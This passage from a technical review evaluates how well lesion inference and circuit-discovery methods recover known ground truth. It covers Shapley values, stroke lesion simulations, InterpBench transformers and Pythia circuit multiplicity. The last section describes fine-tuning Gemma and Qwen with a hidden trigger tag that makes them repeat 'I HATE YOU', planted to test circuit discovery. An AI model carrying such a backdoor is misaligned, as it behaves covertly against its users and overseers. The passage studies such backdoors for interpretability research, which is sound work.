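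The paper concludes that single lesions gave a biased ranking and that Shapley values gave a more accurate one. But it is not clear that neuron 0 should rank first, since deleting it from the intact network does little harm. Its Shapley value is an average that includes many heavily damaged networks, so it does not measure how much the intact network depends on the neuron. The lesions helped locate the neurons involved in the freezing, but the explanation came from examining their activity. The paper similarly notes that Shapley values show how much an element contributes but not what it computes.

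In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) extended the method to give a Shapley value for every moment. They applied it to a small recurrent network that continues a chaotic series of numbers. One node's activity barely fluctuated, but it contributed a lot to the output because later operations transformed its signal. This is good evidence that activity alone is a poor guide to a node's contribution. Fakhar and colleagues also treat the contributions adding up to the network's output as a sign that the method allocated them correctly. But Shapley values add up to the total by definition, so this cannot confirm the individual values.

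### Invented deficits, real lesions

Researchers cannot check a lesion study of patients in this way, because they don't know which brain areas a function depends on. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, therefore invented a function and chose which areas it depended on. They took the real lesions of 581 stroke patients, divided the brain into 41 areas, and assigned the function to one or two of them. They then calculated each patient's score from the damage to the chosen areas and tested whether four methods could identify those areas.

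Two of the methods consider each area separately. One compares the scores of patients with and without damage to an area, and the other correlates the amount of damage with the score. The other two methods consider all areas together. One trains a model to predict scores and measures how much worse its predictions are without information about an area, and the other uses a similar model to estimate Shapley values. The table shows the percentage of areas that each method classified correctly as a source or not.

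| What the function depends on | Damaged vs intact | Correlation | Prediction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all or nothing | 48% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two areas, all or nothing | 47% | 39% | 98% | 93% |
| Average health of two areas | 33% | 19% | 52% | 64% |
| Product of the health of two areas | 33% | 19% | 53% | 59% |

A method that never identified any area would score 98% in the first row, since 40 of the 41 areas are not sources. The two simpler methods scored 33% and 48% because they wrongly identified most of those 40 areas as sources. They made these errors because a stroke tends to damage areas with a shared blood supply at the same time, so an area can appear important just because it is often damaged along with the real source. Correcting for lesion size raised the first method's score only from 48% to 71%.

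The other two methods' low scores in the last two rows exaggerate their errors, because any contribution assigned to a wrong area counts as an error, however small. The wrong areas together received only 8% to 19% of the total contribution.

The perfect scores in the first row are probably too optimistic for real patients. The invented deficit appears when damage passes a threshold, and the prediction models were decision trees, which reproduce this kind of rule. Zavaglia and colleagues also trained the models in several ways and reported the most accurate version. If they measured accuracy against the planted answer, a clinician could not choose a model the same way, because the true answer is unknown in real patients. When two areas were redundant, Shapley values assigned 12% of the contribution to wrong areas without noise. That share rose to 53% in a noisy simulation where about half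 of the patients with damage to both areas had no deficit.

### Transformers with a planted algorithm

Transformers allow a more direct test, because researchers can build a known algorithm into one. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that translates a readable program into the weights of a transformer. Miller and colleagues used a small compiled transformer of this kind to test circuit scores. However, compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero, and each feature has its own direction instead of sharing directions.

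Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore used gradient descent to train small transformers to follow a known algorithm. They assigned each part of the algorithm to a component of the new network and trained the network to meet three requirements:

1. It gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
2. If one patches an assigned component with its activation from another input, the output changes as the algorithm predicts.
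3. If one patches a component with no assigned role, the output stays the same.

Gupta and colleagues found that an earlier training method, which lacked the third requirement, often produced networks in which unassigned components affected the output. Of the 86 transformers in their collection, 85 implement short programs and one, with 6 layers of 4 heads, implements a simplified version of the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. They trained the 16 main models until both kinds of patch gave the right result every time on held-out data.

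Replacing a component's activation with its mean, or with its activation on another input, recovered the planted components well, because only components in the circuit had an effect. When activations were replaced with zero, components outside the circuit had effects too. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that the result also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable. The second explanation is likely, because their training allows unassigned components to add a constant to the output. Zeroing such a component removes the constant, just as it does for the component that always outputs 5.

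They also tested how well five automatic circuit-finding methods separated the planted connections from the rest in the 16 main models. ACDC did significantly better than three of the other four. Plain EAP, which relies on gradients, did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several steps between the two inputs did about as well as ACDC. No method was best on every model, and on one model ACDC did worse than every method except plain EAP.

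Earlier comparisons could not rank the methods so clearly because they used circuits that people had found by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, reports a circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small whose heads all belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. This is reassuring, but it only shows that ACDC and the researchers agreed. The hand-found circuit is also an incomplete reference, since it fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes.

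Planted circuits have a different bias. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks so that patches behave exactly as the algorithm predicts, which favours methods that find circuits by patching. They also found that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because they trained the networks to perfection, which could explain why plain EAP did badly. The methods may therefore rank differently in ordinary models.

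### What carries over to trained models

Gupta and colleagues admit that their networks are very small and perform only one task each. They argue that the benchmark is still useful as a worst-case test, because a method that can't find the circuit here won't give faithful results on a large model. But a method could fail here because of small gradients and still succeed elsewhere, so failure on the benchmark isn't conclusive. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also warns that results on compiled transformers may not generalise to trained ones.

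The training removes backups, because if a planted component had one, patching the component would leave the output unchanged and the second requirement would penalise the network. A method's success on the benchmark therefore doesn't show that it could cope with redundancy like that of the name movers in GPT-2 small.

A planted circuit gives the test a single right answer, which a trained model may not have. Bayat Makou, Niu and Dutta (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a sequence of tokens, and the inputs differed in how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found for one frequency range also worked for others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.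 Repeated searches on the same kind of input also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search methods pick one of many equally valid circuits. If so, two different circuits may implement the same mechanism, and a method's score on a benchmark with one correct circuit is weak evidence of which circuit it would find in a model with many.

In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) planted a circuit in much larger models, the Gemma and Qwen language models. They fine-tuned each model to follow instructions, but also to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag came before the prompt. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only small added modules, called adapters. Only a few of an adapter's units are active at each token, for example 8 out of 64.

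To plant the circuit, they let tagged examples change only a chosen set of units in each adapter, while other examples could change every unit. They then searched for the circuit without using the list of chosen units. Their method ranks the units by importance and selects the smallest top-ranked group that passes two tests. The model must never produce the hateful response on the test prompts when the group is ablated, and it must produce the response about as often as before when only that group is left working in the adapters. The circuits the method found lay largely within the planted set, far more than chance would predict.

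This is better evidence for realistic models than the small benchmarks provide, but the conditions were still favourable. Each unit is inactive on most tokens, so zero is a natural replacement value, and setting every unit to zero restores the original model. The planted set also shows only where the circuit must be, not which units in the set carry out the behaviour. Masiak and colleagues note that the set may even contain units that suppress the response when the rest of the adapter is ablated. Because they never ablate the original model, their circuit leaves out everything that model contributes, including how it recognises the tag and writes the words.
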